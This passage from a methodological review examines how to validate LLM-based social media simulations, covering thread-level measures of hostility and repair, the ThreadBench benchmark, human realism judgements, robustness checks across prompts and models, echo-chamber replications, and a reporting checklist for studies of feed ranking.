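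The run may contain kinds of messages that were rare in the test, such as insults aimed at the user. Earlier errors can also lead to new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 study of long tasks, planted errors in language models' earlier answers and measured the models' accuracy at the hundredth turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, although models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), language models predicted how a piece of software would respond to a series of calls, using their own earlier predictions as the history. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at the second or third call. Unlike conversations, these tasks have right answers, so the figures do not carry over to social networks. But later replies in a simulated thread also depend on earlier simulated replies, and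 a one-turn test does not measure the effect of that dependence.

### Identical on single replies, different in a thread

Suppose that people reply with hostility to civil comments 20% of the time and to hostile comments 60% of the time, while simulated users reply with hostility 20% of the time to both. A researcher who tests only replies to civil comments would find a 20% rate in both groups and conclude that the simulation is realistic.

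Now let a civil post start a chain in which each comment answers the one before. If hₖ is the chance that comment k is hostile, then for people

hₖ₊₁ = 0.2(1 − hₖ) + 0.6hₖ = 0.2 + 0.4hₖ

| Comment in the chain | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 20% |
| 2nd | 28% | 20% |
| 3rd | 31% | 20% |
| 4th | 32% | 20% |
| Long run | 33% | 20% |

The human figure levels off where h = 0.2 + 0.4h, which gives one third.

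A ranking rule can change which comments people answer. If s is the share of replies that answer hostile comments, human hostility is 0.2 + 0.4s. In the long chain, s is one third. If an engagement ranking puts quarrels at the top and half of all replies answer hostile comments, human hostility rises to 40%. If the platform demotes hostile comments until only a tenth of replies answer them, it falls to 24%. The simulation gives 20% under every rule, so the researcher reports that ranking has no effect on tone.

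Correcting the average hostility rate would not help. If 33% of replies in real threads are hostile, the researcher could adjust the simulated users until 33% of their replies are too. The simulation would still show no effect of ranking, because its users would still react the same way to insults and courtesies.

### How far hostility spreads in real threads

The invented figures imply that a hostile comment is three times as likely as a civil one to get a hostile reply. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found a ratio of 2.39 in 1.25 million comments on news articles, which human raters had labelled as toxic or not. About 7.6% of the comments were toxic, so this ratio corresponds to roughly 16% of toxic comments and 7% of the others getting toxic replies.

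With these numbers, ranking has a much smaller effect than in the invented example. If a rule doubled the share of replies that answer toxic comments, from 7.6% to 15.2%, the formula would give an overall toxicity of about 8.3%. Even this estimate assumes that toxic comments cause the toxic replies, but an inflammatory article may provoke both. The ratio also depends on how many people rate each comment. It fell to 1.63 when Yue and Vance used one rater per comment instead of all of them, because a single person's labels contain more errors.

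Toxicity in these threads fell slightly with depth, by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply. This is compatible with the ratio of 2.39. Hostility climbs in the invented chain only because the opening post is civil. If a third of opening posts were hostile, the share would stay at a third throughout. Hostility can therefore spread from comment to reply without rising with depth, so a study should report both measures.

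Using a language model to label the comments can make the second measure badly wrong. When Claude Haiku labelled the same comments, toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 points per level. Yue and Vance traced most of the false rise to the word "you". Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku marked as toxic 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so the error grows with depth. Rewriting "you" as "they" removed two thirds of the false rise.

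A program can agree closely with human labels overall and still make such an error. Yue and Vance prove that a program scoring 0.9 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, could give any result from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. They recommend having people label a well-chosen sample and using it to correct the program's result. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise. The problem is urgent because Perspective API, which produced many earlier measurements, closes at the end of 2026.

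Simulated threads have given mixed results. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a former rival of Reddit. The simulated users had no memory of their own, and their prompts included at most three earlier messages from the thread. Toxicity appeared to rise with depth in the thread, but a shuffling test showed that the pattern came entirely from the difference between opening posts and comments. That difference was also too small, since comments were 1.4 times as toxic as opening posts in the simulation and about six times as toxic on the real forum. The simulated forum was somewhat more toxic overall than the real one, even though its comments were too mild. Making the simulated users milder to match the real average would therefore have made the comments less realistic.

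*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) found a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of simulated comments and that of their replies, and treats this as proof that the users influence one another. The correlation could also arise if users with toxic personas gathered in the same threads. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) separates these explanations better by running each simulated thread twice from the same real post in r/politics, a Reddit community. One user is told to be toxic in the first run and neutral in the second, and everything else stays the same. With 200 such pairs for each of seven thread layouts, a consistent difference in the other users' comments must come from that user. Researchers would still need a comparable figure from human users to judge whether the simulated influence is too strong or too weak.

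### What exists only in a thread

Hostility is one of several things that a single reply cannot show.

| Property | A way to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Change in the share of hostile comments per level of depth, and how much likelier hostile comments are than civil ones to get hostile replies | A labelling program that mistakes direct address for hostility |
| Repair | Share of replies to hostile comments that are civil, and the average number of hostile comments in a row | People who leave after an insult, which ends the quarrel without repairing anything |
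| Reply depth | Average number of reply links between a comment and the opening post | Two people arguing at length while everyone else has left |
| Branching | Average number of reply links between any two messages in the thread, known as structural virality | Differences in thread size, since larger threads can score higher |
| Who returns | Share of users who write again after someone has answered them | Users who return only to insult |
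| Engagement with arguments | Share of replies to opponents that take up a point from the comment they answer, as judged by human readers | Replies so general that they would fit under any comment |

In the invented example, 40% of human replies to hostile comments are civil, compared with 80% of simulated ones. Once a chain turns hostile, it therefore stays hostile for an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 comments among humans and 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the simulation. The simulation would make hostile exchanges look half as long as they are.

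Even small threads with the same average depth can branch differently. Suppose a post gets four comments. In one thread, two people comment on the post and each gets one reply. In another, two people comment on the post and one of them gets both replies. The average depth is 1.5 in both, but structural virality is 2.0 in the first and 1.8 in the second. A ranking rule that concentrates attention on one comment could produce this kind of change without making the thread deeper.

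Measuring who returns to a thread requires simulated users who persist through it. Tomašević and colleagues counted the pairs of users who had more than one exchange. These pairs made up 8.7% of all pairs in contact on the real forum and 5.9% in the simulation. The researchers link such gaps partly to the simulated users' lack of memory.

The last property is the hardest to measure and probably the most important for public debate. Human readers could judge whether each reply addresses the comment above it, in a mix of real replies and replies moved from elsewhere in the discussion. If the moved replies address the comment almost as often as the real ones, the users are talking past each other. A toxicity score cannot detect this, because two people can be polite without answering each other's points.

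### ThreadBench

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadBench*, provide the most extensive test so far of whether simulated threads resemble real ones. They collected 9,817 Reddit threads on eight broad subjects, including news, health, films and mobile phones. They compare real and simulated threads on 12 measures in four families:

| Family | Measures |
|---|---|
| Uniformity | How much the comments share exact wording, phrasing and meaning (three measures) |
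| Expression | Share of personal stories; variety of emotions |
| Tone | Shares of polite, neutral and impolite comments; share of replies that disagree with what they answer |
| Interaction | Average depth; structural virality; variation in comment length |

Each measure gives one number per thread. The researchers use two statistical tests to compare these numbers for 150 simulated threads and 150 real ones on the same subject. The Mann–Whitney test checks whether one group tends to have higher values than the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can also detect a difference in spread. If half the real threads were very shallow and half very deep, while every simulated thread was in between, the first test might miss the difference but the second would detect it.

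A simulation passes on a measure if neither test finds a significant difference (both p-values are at least 0.05). As a check, Yu and colleagues compared random groups of real threads with each other, and 94.3% of these comparisons passed. They note that a pass does not prove the distributions are the same. With only 150 threads on each side, both tests can miss small differences.

They tested the simulator OASIS and SynthPAI, a program that generates Reddit discussions from invented personal profiles. They also tested their own method, ThreadPDG, which plans a thread before writing it. The table shows the range of pass rates across the eight subjects.

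| Language model | OASIS | SynthPAI | ThreadPDG, one draft | ThreadPDG, up to three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0–8% | 0–17% | 33–58% | 67–92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8–17% | 0–17% | 25–67% | 58–100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0–8% | 0–17% | 17–33% | 17–42% |

The paper's headline range for ThreadPDG, 58–100%, leaves out GPT-4o-mini, with which the method did much worse.

The two older systems, OASIS and SynthPAI, failed in opposite ways on comment length and replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, OASIS users wrote a median of 56 words per comment and SynthPAI users wrote 7, compared with 19 in real threads. In real threads, 46% of comments answered another comment, compared with 85% in SynthPAI and none in OASIS. In an OASIS thread about whether a monitor is better than a TV for gaming, all 14 comments mentioned a desk. About a third of comments in both systems opened with agreement, compared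 with 6% of real ones.

The 12 measures cover more than any one-turn test, but most of them ignore the order of comments. The share of impolite comments is the same whether the insults follow one another or are scattered through the thread. In the invented example, simulated users who were hostile a third of the time, whatever the previous comments were like, would therefore have the right average. Only the differences between threads could reveal the problem, because hostility that passes from comment to comment makes some threads much worse than others.

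### A thread planned from a real one

To generate a new thread, ThreadPDG first turns a real one into a template with one slot per comment, keeping the reply links and the rough length of each comment. A language model then reads the real thread and plans what each comment in the new thread should contribute. A second model, which does not see the real thread, writes the comments from these plans. Finally, the program combines the best branches of up to three drafts, where a branch is a top-level comment and everything below it.

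In the last step, "best" has a precise meaning. For each new thread, the program draws another real thread at random as a target and chooses the branches that minimise

J = Σ wₘ · ((xₘ − tₘ) / IQRₘ)²

Here xₘ is the new thread's value on measure m, tₘ is the target's value, wₘ is a weight, and IQRₘ is the width of the middle half of real values. The program thus selects branches by the same kind of measures that ThreadBench scores. Yu and colleagues kept the target threads separate from the test threads, so the method cannot simply copy the test threads. It still optimises for the test, though, and the results for one draft show that much of its lead comes from this step.

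ThreadPDG passes two of the 12 measures, depth and structural virality, almost automatically because they depend only on the reply tree, which it copies. With GPT-4o-mini, they were the only measures it passed on the subject of cameras.

Because the tree is copied, a high pass rate also does not show that the method can predict threads under a new ranking rule. The original thread grew under Reddit's own ranking, which shaped the tree by affecting which comments people saw first and answered, and which they never reached. Under a different rule, they would have seen and answered different comments. ThreadPDG has no step at which a user reads a ranked list and decides what to answer, so a researcher cannot apply the new rule. To get the right tree, the researcher would need a real thread that grew under that rule, which is what the simulation was supposed to replace. Yu and colleagues present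 the method as a case study and leave generating threads without a real example to future work.

Other ways of fixing the tree have the same problem. *LLMberjack* (2026) generates discussions in which each of four users answers every message, including their own, until there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 messages. It does this to give human editors plenty of material to trim into a conversation. These discussions cannot show what a ranking rule does, because no user ever ignores a comment.

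### Threads that look real

Yu and colleagues also asked people to tell real threads from simulated ones. Each of the 436 raters read eight of 240 pairs and, for each pair, either picked the thread they thought was real or answered that they could not tell. A pair counted as "not distinguished" if the votes for the simulated thread and for "cannot distinguish" together outnumbered the votes for the real one. By this standard, people failed to distinguish 78.7% of ThreadPDG's threads, 61.1% of those from OASIS and 58.7% of those from SynthPAI.

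The standard is lenient. If raters picked one of the three answers at random, two thirds of their votes would count towards "not distinguished", and most pairs would be classed that way. The OASIS result is also a reason for caution about human judgements in general, because most of its threads passed even though they failed nearly every statistical measure and contained no conversation.

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, asked a stricter question, with no option to abstain. Their 203 participants saw a real Reddit conversation beside a generated one of the same length and structure, and mistook the generated one for the real one 39% of the time. They were correct 56% of the time when Llama 3 wrote the generated conversation and 66% when GPT-4o did. Longer conversations were not significantly easier to identify (p = 0.36), although the researchers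 had expected the models' errors to accumulate. On the longest conversations, which had 16 comments, participants did little better than chance, perhaps because they had stopped reading carefully.

Both studies show that language models can write passable threads. But studying ranking means finding out whether a thread would have gone differently with another comment at the top, which a reader cannot tell from one finished thread.

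### What one-turn tests are still good for

A simulated user who writes the wrong kind of reply to a recorded post is unlikely to do better in a thread, so a one-turn test can be used to reject bad models and takes little computing. It also helps researchers choose between ways of building users. The BLEU scores for single replies helped to show that past posts work better than biographies in a prompt. Schwager and colleagues also found that a prompted model needed about five past exchanges before the length of its replies stabilised, and that a fine-tuned model was still improving at 29. Finding this out with whole threads would have taken far more computing.

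Some questions concern only one reaction, such as whether users are more likely to like the first item in a feed than the tenth, or how far an insulting post moves a reader, as in the single-step tests by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues.

A one-turn test can even catch the error in the invented example if it includes hostile comments. Fifty recorded replies to such comments would be enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 20%. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for civil and hostile comments, for allies and opponents, and for opening posts and replies. A one-turn test still cannot detect behaviour that depends on the longer history, such as a user tolerating two insults and losing patience at the third.

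### What a valid thread study needs

Training data should include exchanges in which the same person speaks more than once, with the earlier turns in the prompt. *Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned users in long simulations of public meetings, measuring how reliably simulated speech could be matched to the person it was meant to imitate. On one dataset, matching accuracy fell by 0.302 and 0.353 between early and late turns for two kinds of prompted user, but rose by 0.160 and 0.109 for fine-tuned ones. The paper suggests that accuracy rose because the growing transcript came to resemble the training data. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean greater realism, because a caricature is also easy to recognise.

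Researchers should keep whole threads out of training, not just single replies, along with some users and subjects. They can then give the simulation the first few comments of a held-out thread, run it many times to continue the thread, and compare the results with what happened. No simulation can reproduce a thread word for word, because the participants themselves might have replied differently. But if the range of simulated outcomes is right, the real thread's depth or hostility should fall within the middle 90% of simulated values for about nine threads out of ten.

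Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *PsyMemBehav*. They used 5.57 million recorded actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. For each action, their simulated user chooses which post or comment to react to, then whether to comment, like or repost, and then writes any text. They tested the simulated users on later behaviour held out of training and on continuing real threads. In the second test, the average error in statistics about the whole comment section was 0.081, the lowest of the systems they compared.

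Simulated users gradually stop following their personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the persona at the top of the prompt loses influence as the conversation below it grows. Another is that training has rewarded models for agreeable answers. If two simulated opponents in a thread become friendly after eight comments, they may have reconciled, or the model may have slipped back into its usual politeness.

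*SPASM* (2026) offers a way to tell the difference. Before each turn, the researcher asks a separate copy of the simulated user a fixed set of questions about the persona. The copy has the same instructions and the same conversation so far. Its answers never enter the conversation, so the check does not affect it. If the answers move away from those given at the start, the user is drifting.

Training can reduce drift. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for staying consistent with their persona, with their own earlier lines and in their answers to questions about themselves. This cut inconsistency by more than 55% in simulated patients, students and chat partners. A study of public debate should use such rewards with care, because people sometimes change their minds or lose their tempers,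 and a simulated user trained never to contradict an earlier line might be impossible to persuade. The questions used to check consistency should cover things that a conversation cannot change, such as age, occupation and past votes, and leave opinions free to change.

The ranking rule under study has to order the comments below a post as well as the posts in the feed. Each simulated user should see only the top few comments and decide whether to reply to any of them. Any reply should then join the comments that the rule ranks next. The researcher should log every comment shown to each user, to separate how often the rule showed hostile comments from how often users chose to reply to them.

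This requires a model of people who read a comment and do nothing, as most readers do. Zhang and colleagues could not build one because their data record what people did but not what they saw. The same gap weakened the reply predictor of Münker and colleagues. To close it, researchers would need exposure data from a platform, or from volunteers who let them record their screens.

The final check also needs human threads written under more than one rule. An event like Meta's 2021 change to its comment ranking could supply them. Researchers could fit a simulation to threads from before such a change, switch the rule in the simulation, and see whether the simulated threads change as the real ones did.

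## Testing whether a result survives changes to the simulation

If a simulated population ends up less segregated under a bridging rule than under an engagement ranking, the cause may be the rule itself, chance, or an incidental choice in the simulation, such as how many rounds each user remembers or whether personas are written as lists or paragraphs. A platform could learn little from a result that disappears when such a choice changes.

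Researchers can run five checks, usually in this order: repeat the runs, pair the conditions, vary the settings, change the language model, and remove the suspected cause. In each check, they should look at the difference in results between the ranking rules, not the level under either rule. Suppose that when personas are written as lists, a segregation score is 0.60 under the old rule and 0.50 under the new one. When personas are written as paragraphs, the scores are 0.40 and 0.30. Changing the format lowers the score by 0.20, twice as much as changing the rule does, but the new rule lowers it by 0.10 in both formats. If the scores for paragraphs were 0.40 and 0.45 instead, the new rule would increase segregation in that format, reversing the conclusion.

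Few published simulations have been checked this way. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations found by March 2025 in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and recorded the main methods of validation, sometimes more than one per study. Twelve relied on human or language-model judgement, 14 on informal resemblance to known social patterns, and 12 on data from real people. Almost none relied mainly on internal checks such as varying the settings. The review's main finding is that many studies tested only whether their simulated users seemed "believable", and that even the most rigorous did not show their output was accurate enough for its purpose.

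Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so a simulation that reproduces a known pattern does not show which mechanism caused it. The review also reports that researchers could almost never replicate the older rule-based simulations, and that some of those findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

### Repeating and pairing runs

Suppose opinion polarisation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the remote-work simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, and a researcher makes ten runs under each of two rules. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the averages is

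2.10 × 0.15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.14

where 2.10 is the usual multiplier for two groups of ten. An effect of 0.05 would be lost in the noise. To bring the margin down to 0.05, the researcher would need about 70 runs per rule.

Pairing is cheaper. The researcher creates ten starting points, each with its own network, personas and opinions, and runs both rules from each one. Some networks polarise more than others under any rule, but that affects both runs of a pair and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two runs of a pair, the margin becomes

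2.26 × 0.15 × √(2(1 − ρ)/10)

The margin is 0.15 when ρ is 0, 0.11 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.05 when ρ is 0.9. Pairing therefore narrows the margin a great deal if the starting point accounts for most of the variation, and widens it slightly if the starting point accounts for none. Pairing does not cancel a language model's own randomness, and two paired runs diverge as soon as one user writes something different. Researchers should report the spread of the paired differences so that readers can see how much the pairing helped.

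Having very few pairs also limits the choice of test. Bin Tareaf, who used the same random seeds in each condition, points out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired data, cannot give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ with n pairs. The minimum is 0.0625 with five pairs, which is too high for any result to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.0078 with eight.

Testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely. If a researcher makes 20 comparisons and no rule has any effect, on average one comparison will still be significant at the 5% level. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

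### Five changes to an echo chamber

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks that support it. They distinguish conditions that are part of the phenomenon, such as who is connected to whom, from conditions that are not, such as the layout of a prompt. If a result depends on the first kind, the researcher should narrow the claim to the networks where it holds. If it depends on the second kind, the result may reflect the program more than society.

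The test used 100 users simulated by GPT-5.2, who discussed the regulation of advanced AI for 15 rounds, with 30 runs per setting. The users' stances and ties never changed, so the study measures who reposted or answered whom, not opinion polarisation. The table shows the share of interactions between users on the same side and the assortativity, which is 0 under random mixing.

| Change | Same-side share | Assortativity | Verdict of Ye and colleagues |
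|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' similarity at the start: low, medium, high | 0.462, 0.542, 0.538 | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | An echo chamber appears only in some networks |
| Which side holds the best-connected positions | 0.690 to 0.759 | No significant change | Affects strength, not presence |
| Chance of being active: 0.3 or 0.5 | No significant change | No significant change | No sensitivity detected |
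| Rounds remembered: 2 or 4 | No significant change | No significant change | No sensitivity detected |
| Posts in the feed: 5 or 10 | 0.542, 0.568 | 0.247, 0.277 | A longer feed strengthens it |

The first conclusion depends on the measure. Ye and colleagues treat a same-side share above 0.5 as an echo chamber, so their conclusion changes between low and medium similarity. But assortativity is above 0 even in the low-similarity network, so users there still favoured their own side more than expected by chance. The second conclusion also depends on the measure, because putting one side in the best-connected positions gives that side more of the interactions, which can raise the same-side share even if nobody's preferences change. Assortativity, which corrects for this, showed no significant effect.

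Later in the year, the same team's *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used paired runs and the Holm correction. With GPT-5.2, two of the three conclusions about the smaller settings changed. The chance of being active now shifted assortativity by 0.068 and the same-side share by 0.032, both highly significant. The effects of feed length on these measures shrank to 0.001 and 0.006 respectively, neither significant. Memory length still had no detectable effect with GPT-5.2, but it did with the three other models.

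The earlier p-values were uncorrected, so the feed-length result may have been a false positive. Low precision probably does not explain why the first study missed the effect of activity, because its 95% interval for the same-side share in the standard setting was only 0.017 wide. The two studies may have differed in the range of settings, the prompts or the version of the model. Someone who read only the first paper would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which settings matter.

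The later study also wrote the personas as prose instead of bullet points, which lowered GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.194, more than the gap of 0.145 between the least and most similar networks in the first study. Paired users chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but chose the same person to answer or repost only 55.1% of the time. The change in assortativity was 0.035 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and not significant with Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek.

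Testing one user at a time can miss such sensitivity. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona as either a paragraph or a descriptive list in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the format changed the cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two copies of the model played each other, changing the format lowered cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. With DeepSeek, interaction instead reduced the effect of the format.

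These tests show that changing the format can alter the outcome more than many ranking rules do. None of them compared ranking rules, so they don't show whether a change of format would alter a rule's effect.

Ye and colleagues also answer several objections. To the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices, they reply that other fields have standard ways to deal with this, such as testing a statistical model on data it has not seen, and that simulation needs its own. Another objection is that testing takes too many resources. They accept that nobody can test everything, and suggest matching the effort to the claim. A further objection is that simulated users are not people, and they concede that even a robust simulation may be weaker evidence than a study of people.

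### A ranking effect that came and went

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) presents EASE, which divides a simulation into its environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation so that researchers can replace one part and keep the rest. The paper tests whether users are more active with a personalised feed than with a chronological one. Each feed held ten posts, and each setting had ten paired runs. The table shows the average number of actions per active user per round.

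| Language model and setting | Chronological | Personalised | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, at most 12 actions | 11.21 | 11.41 | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B, at most 20 actions | 15.60 | 16.91 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-4B, strict instruction to act realistically | 10.08 | 10.70 | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B, same instruction, reasoning first | 2.11 | 2.14 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict instruction | 12.95 | 16.24 | Yes |
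| Qwen3.5-9B, same instruction, reasoning first | 2.30 | 2.27 | No |

In the first row, users were close to the limit under both feeds, which left no room for a difference. Raising the limit revealed one, but 16 actions on ten posts is implausible. When the prompts made the number of actions more realistic, the effect disappeared. The smaller numbers alone don't explain this, because the personalised feed had raised activity by about 8% in the second row, which would be about 0.18 actions in the fourth. The runs there varied so little (a standard deviation of about 0.1) that a difference of that size should have shown up.

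The paper could have reported that personalisation increases activity or that it has no effect, depending on which row a researcher had stopped at. The most realistic rows suggest no effect, at least with these two small models.

### Taking an earlier echo-chamber study apart

Sarangi and colleagues also used EASE to rebuild *Decoding Echo Chambers*, a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which users mostly saw neighbours with similar beliefs. They tested a scale-free network, which has a few very well-connected users; a small-world network, which has tight circles of friends; and a random network. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users, and each replication figure averages five runs. The table shows how much each measure changed during the run.

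| Network | Version | Polarisation | Correlation between neighbours' beliefs | Disagreement between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | Original | +0.584 | +0.670 | −0.471 |
| Scale-free | Replication | +0.590 | +0.579 | −0.362 |
| Small-world | Original | +0.584 | +0.400 | −0.185 |
| Small-world | Replication | +0.520 | +0.296 | +0.023 |
| Random | Original | +0.936 | +0.486 | +0.164 |
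| Random | Replication | +0.460 | +0.353 | +0.048 |

The result for the scale-free network replicated well. In the small-world network, disagreement between neighbours fell in the original but not in the replication. The random network polarised most in the original and least in the replication, so any conclusion about which type of network is most dangerous would have reversed. When Sarangi and colleagues ran the original code, they also could not reproduce the published numbers, though the general trends held. They suspect that the differences came from chance and from changes to the language model behind the provider's interface.

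They then changed the feed in the scale-free network. Final polarisation was 2.722 when users saw similar neighbours, 2.431 when they saw random ones and 1.796 when they saw opponents. Polarisation had started at 2.132, so a feed that ignored beliefs still produced about half the increase seen with similar neighbours. The correlation between neighbours' beliefs differed little across the three feeds (0.382, 0.447 and 0.412 respectively).

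Next, they moved the users to a platform resembling Twitter, where they could post, reply, repost and like, and changed parts of the users themselves:

| Version | Final polarisation | Final correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original memory, with reminders of the user's own last opinion | 2.990 | 0.411 |
| No reminders | 2.695 | 0.295 |
| Simpler memory | 2.641 | 0.193 |
| Simpler memory, no reminders | 2.391 | 0.120 |
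| Original memory and reminders, Qwen3.5-4B instead of GPT-4o-mini | 2.605 | −0.110 |

Simplifying the memory and removing the reminders together eliminated about 70% of the increase in polarisation. Removing only the reminders made users change their beliefs more than twice as much from step to step. The echo chamber therefore came partly from a line in the prompt that a programmer might consider routine. With Qwen, polarisation still rose, but the correlation between neighbours stayed negative, close to its starting value of −0.197.

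Polarisation differed by 0.93 between the feeds with similar and opposing neighbours, a larger difference than any of these incidental choices made. The evidence here is therefore stronger for a claim about feeds and polarisation than for one about neighbours growing alike, because how alike neighbours became depended much more on memory and model than on the feed. Repeating the feed comparison with Qwen and with the simpler memory would be the decisive test, but Sarangi and colleagues did not do this.

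### Changing the language model

Bin Tareaf gives the clearest warning against relying on one model. In 991 runs, he varied the mix of personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, in populations of 100 users. His main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and he used five others with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

In his robustness audit, he changed the network type, activity, memory, feed length, temperature (how random the model's word choice is) and, in one variant, the language model itself. He then checked whether highly open and highly neurotic populations still differed from the baseline in the same direction. Six of the eight effects on polarisation and segregation kept their sign in all eight variants. This test is lenient because an effect can shrink greatly and still pass. For example, the reduction in opinion variance among highly open users ranged from 0.067 to 0.306.

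A fuller replication on Qwen2.5-14B was much less reassuring. Across ten personality conditions, the direction of the effect matched the main model six times for opinion variance, six times for replies between opposing sides and four times for extremity. Random guessing would give five matches on average. The six effects that had passed the audit kept their direction on this model, but not all of them did on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, highly neurotic populations had an opinion variance 1.78 below the baseline, compared with 0.27 above it in the main model.

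An interaction between openness and agreeableness was more consistent across models. In the main model, greater openness increased opinion variance among disagreeable users, from 0.53 to 1.38, but reduced it among agreeable ones, from 0.97 to 0.44. The same kind of interaction appeared in three of the four models that passed Bin Tareaf's test of whether the personality instructions had worked. He added one of the test's criteria after seeing a model that failed it, and acknowledges that excluding this model removed an apparent counterexample.

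The choice of topics also affected the results. When Bin Tareaf increased the number of contested topics from two to six, five effects that had not been close to zero reversed direction.

### Whether stronger models change the results

Most of the simulations described so far use GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. There are good reasons to use these weaker models. Bin Tareaf ran his whole study on one consumer graphics card, and a typical run took about three minutes. Because he ran the models locally, no provider could change them partway through the study.

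Stronger models change results, but not in a consistent direction. In the activity experiment by Sarangi and colleagues, the larger Qwen model still responded to the personalised feed under the strict instruction, while the smaller one did not. In another of their experiments, GPT-4o wrote more varied posts than GPT-4o-mini, but rewording GPT-4o-mini's instructions had a larger effect on how distinct its users sounded than switching models did. Bin Tareaf found no steady trend with model size. The interaction between openness and agreeableness appeared at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters but not at 7 billion.

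A stronger model is not necessarily more robust or realistic. In Ye and colleagues' echo-chamber test, persona format affected GPT-5.2 more than any other model, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change in assortativity. Chang and colleagues' friendship networks were also less realistic with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the effect of a ranking rule on simulated users built with them is unknown. A sensible compromise is to run most of the checks with a cheap model, then repeat the main comparison with the strongest model the budget allows. If the results differ, researchers have to compare both with human data to decide which to trust, since a more capable model does not necessarily imitate people better.

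### Removing the suspected cause

A result can also come from the tools used to produce or measure it. Bin Tareaf suspected this of two features of his own design. His feed had a built-in preference for like-minded authors, and the private question he used to measure opinions reminded users of their previous answer and of the average opinion in the posts they had seen.

He removed each feature in turn and repeated ten conditions. Without the feed's preference for similar opinions, 33 of 36 personality effects kept their direction, and their ranking by size hardly changed. This shows that the feed did not create the differences between personality mixes, but it could still increase segregation equally in every population.

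Without Bin Tareaf's reminders, 29 of 36 effects kept their direction, and opinions became more extreme. Sarangi and colleagues, by contrast, found less polarisation after removing reminders. The results probably differ because Sarangi's reminders contained only the user's own opinion, which keeps opinions from shifting, while Bin Tareaf's also contained the feed's average opinion, which draws users' opinions closer together. In both studies, the question used to measure opinions also influenced them.

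Bin Tareaf also asked every population about pizza toppings. A condition that makes users answer more emphatically on every subject can look like it causes political polarisation. In the main model, the spread of opinions on pizza was unrelated to extremity on the political topics (a correlation of −0.06). In Qwen2.5-14B the correlation was 0.37, so some of the apparent extremity probably came from a general tendency to choose strong answers. A study of feeds could easily add the same control by checking whether a new ranking rule also changes opinions on a subject that never appears in the feed.

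The most direct removal test for a claim about ranking is to replace the ranking rule with a random selection of the same number of posts, as suggested earlier for the remote-work simulation.

### A reporting checklist

Ye and colleagues propose an audit card on which researchers state the claim, choose the changes to test, fix the criteria in advance, report the effects and limit the conclusion accordingly. Combined with the problems described above, this suggests the following list for a study of ranking or filtering:

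- State the claim, the main measure and the smallest difference that would matter before running the comparison.
- Give the number of runs per rule, and say what the paired runs have in common at the start.
- Report the difference between the rules with its margin of error, and the spread of the paired differences.
- State how many comparisons the study made and how it corrected for them.
- Report how many posts users received under each rule, and how often they reached a limit on their actions.
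- Publish the full personas, prompts and opinion questions, including any reminders of earlier answers.
- Name the exact model version, its temperature and the dates of the runs.
- List every setting varied, its range, and the effect of the ranking rule at each value.
- Repeat the main comparison with a model from another developer and with a stronger model.
- Report what happened after replacing the rule with a random selection, and include a control topic.
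- List the results that failed a check and the choices that nobody tested.
- Limit the conclusion to the networks, settings and models in which the difference held.

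## Comparing simulations with experiments on people

A ranking rule may produce an effect in every version of a simulation but not among people. To find out, researchers need experiments that change real users' feeds. Several large experiments have done this, and any effects they found on political attitudes were small.

### The 2023 results from Facebook and Instagram

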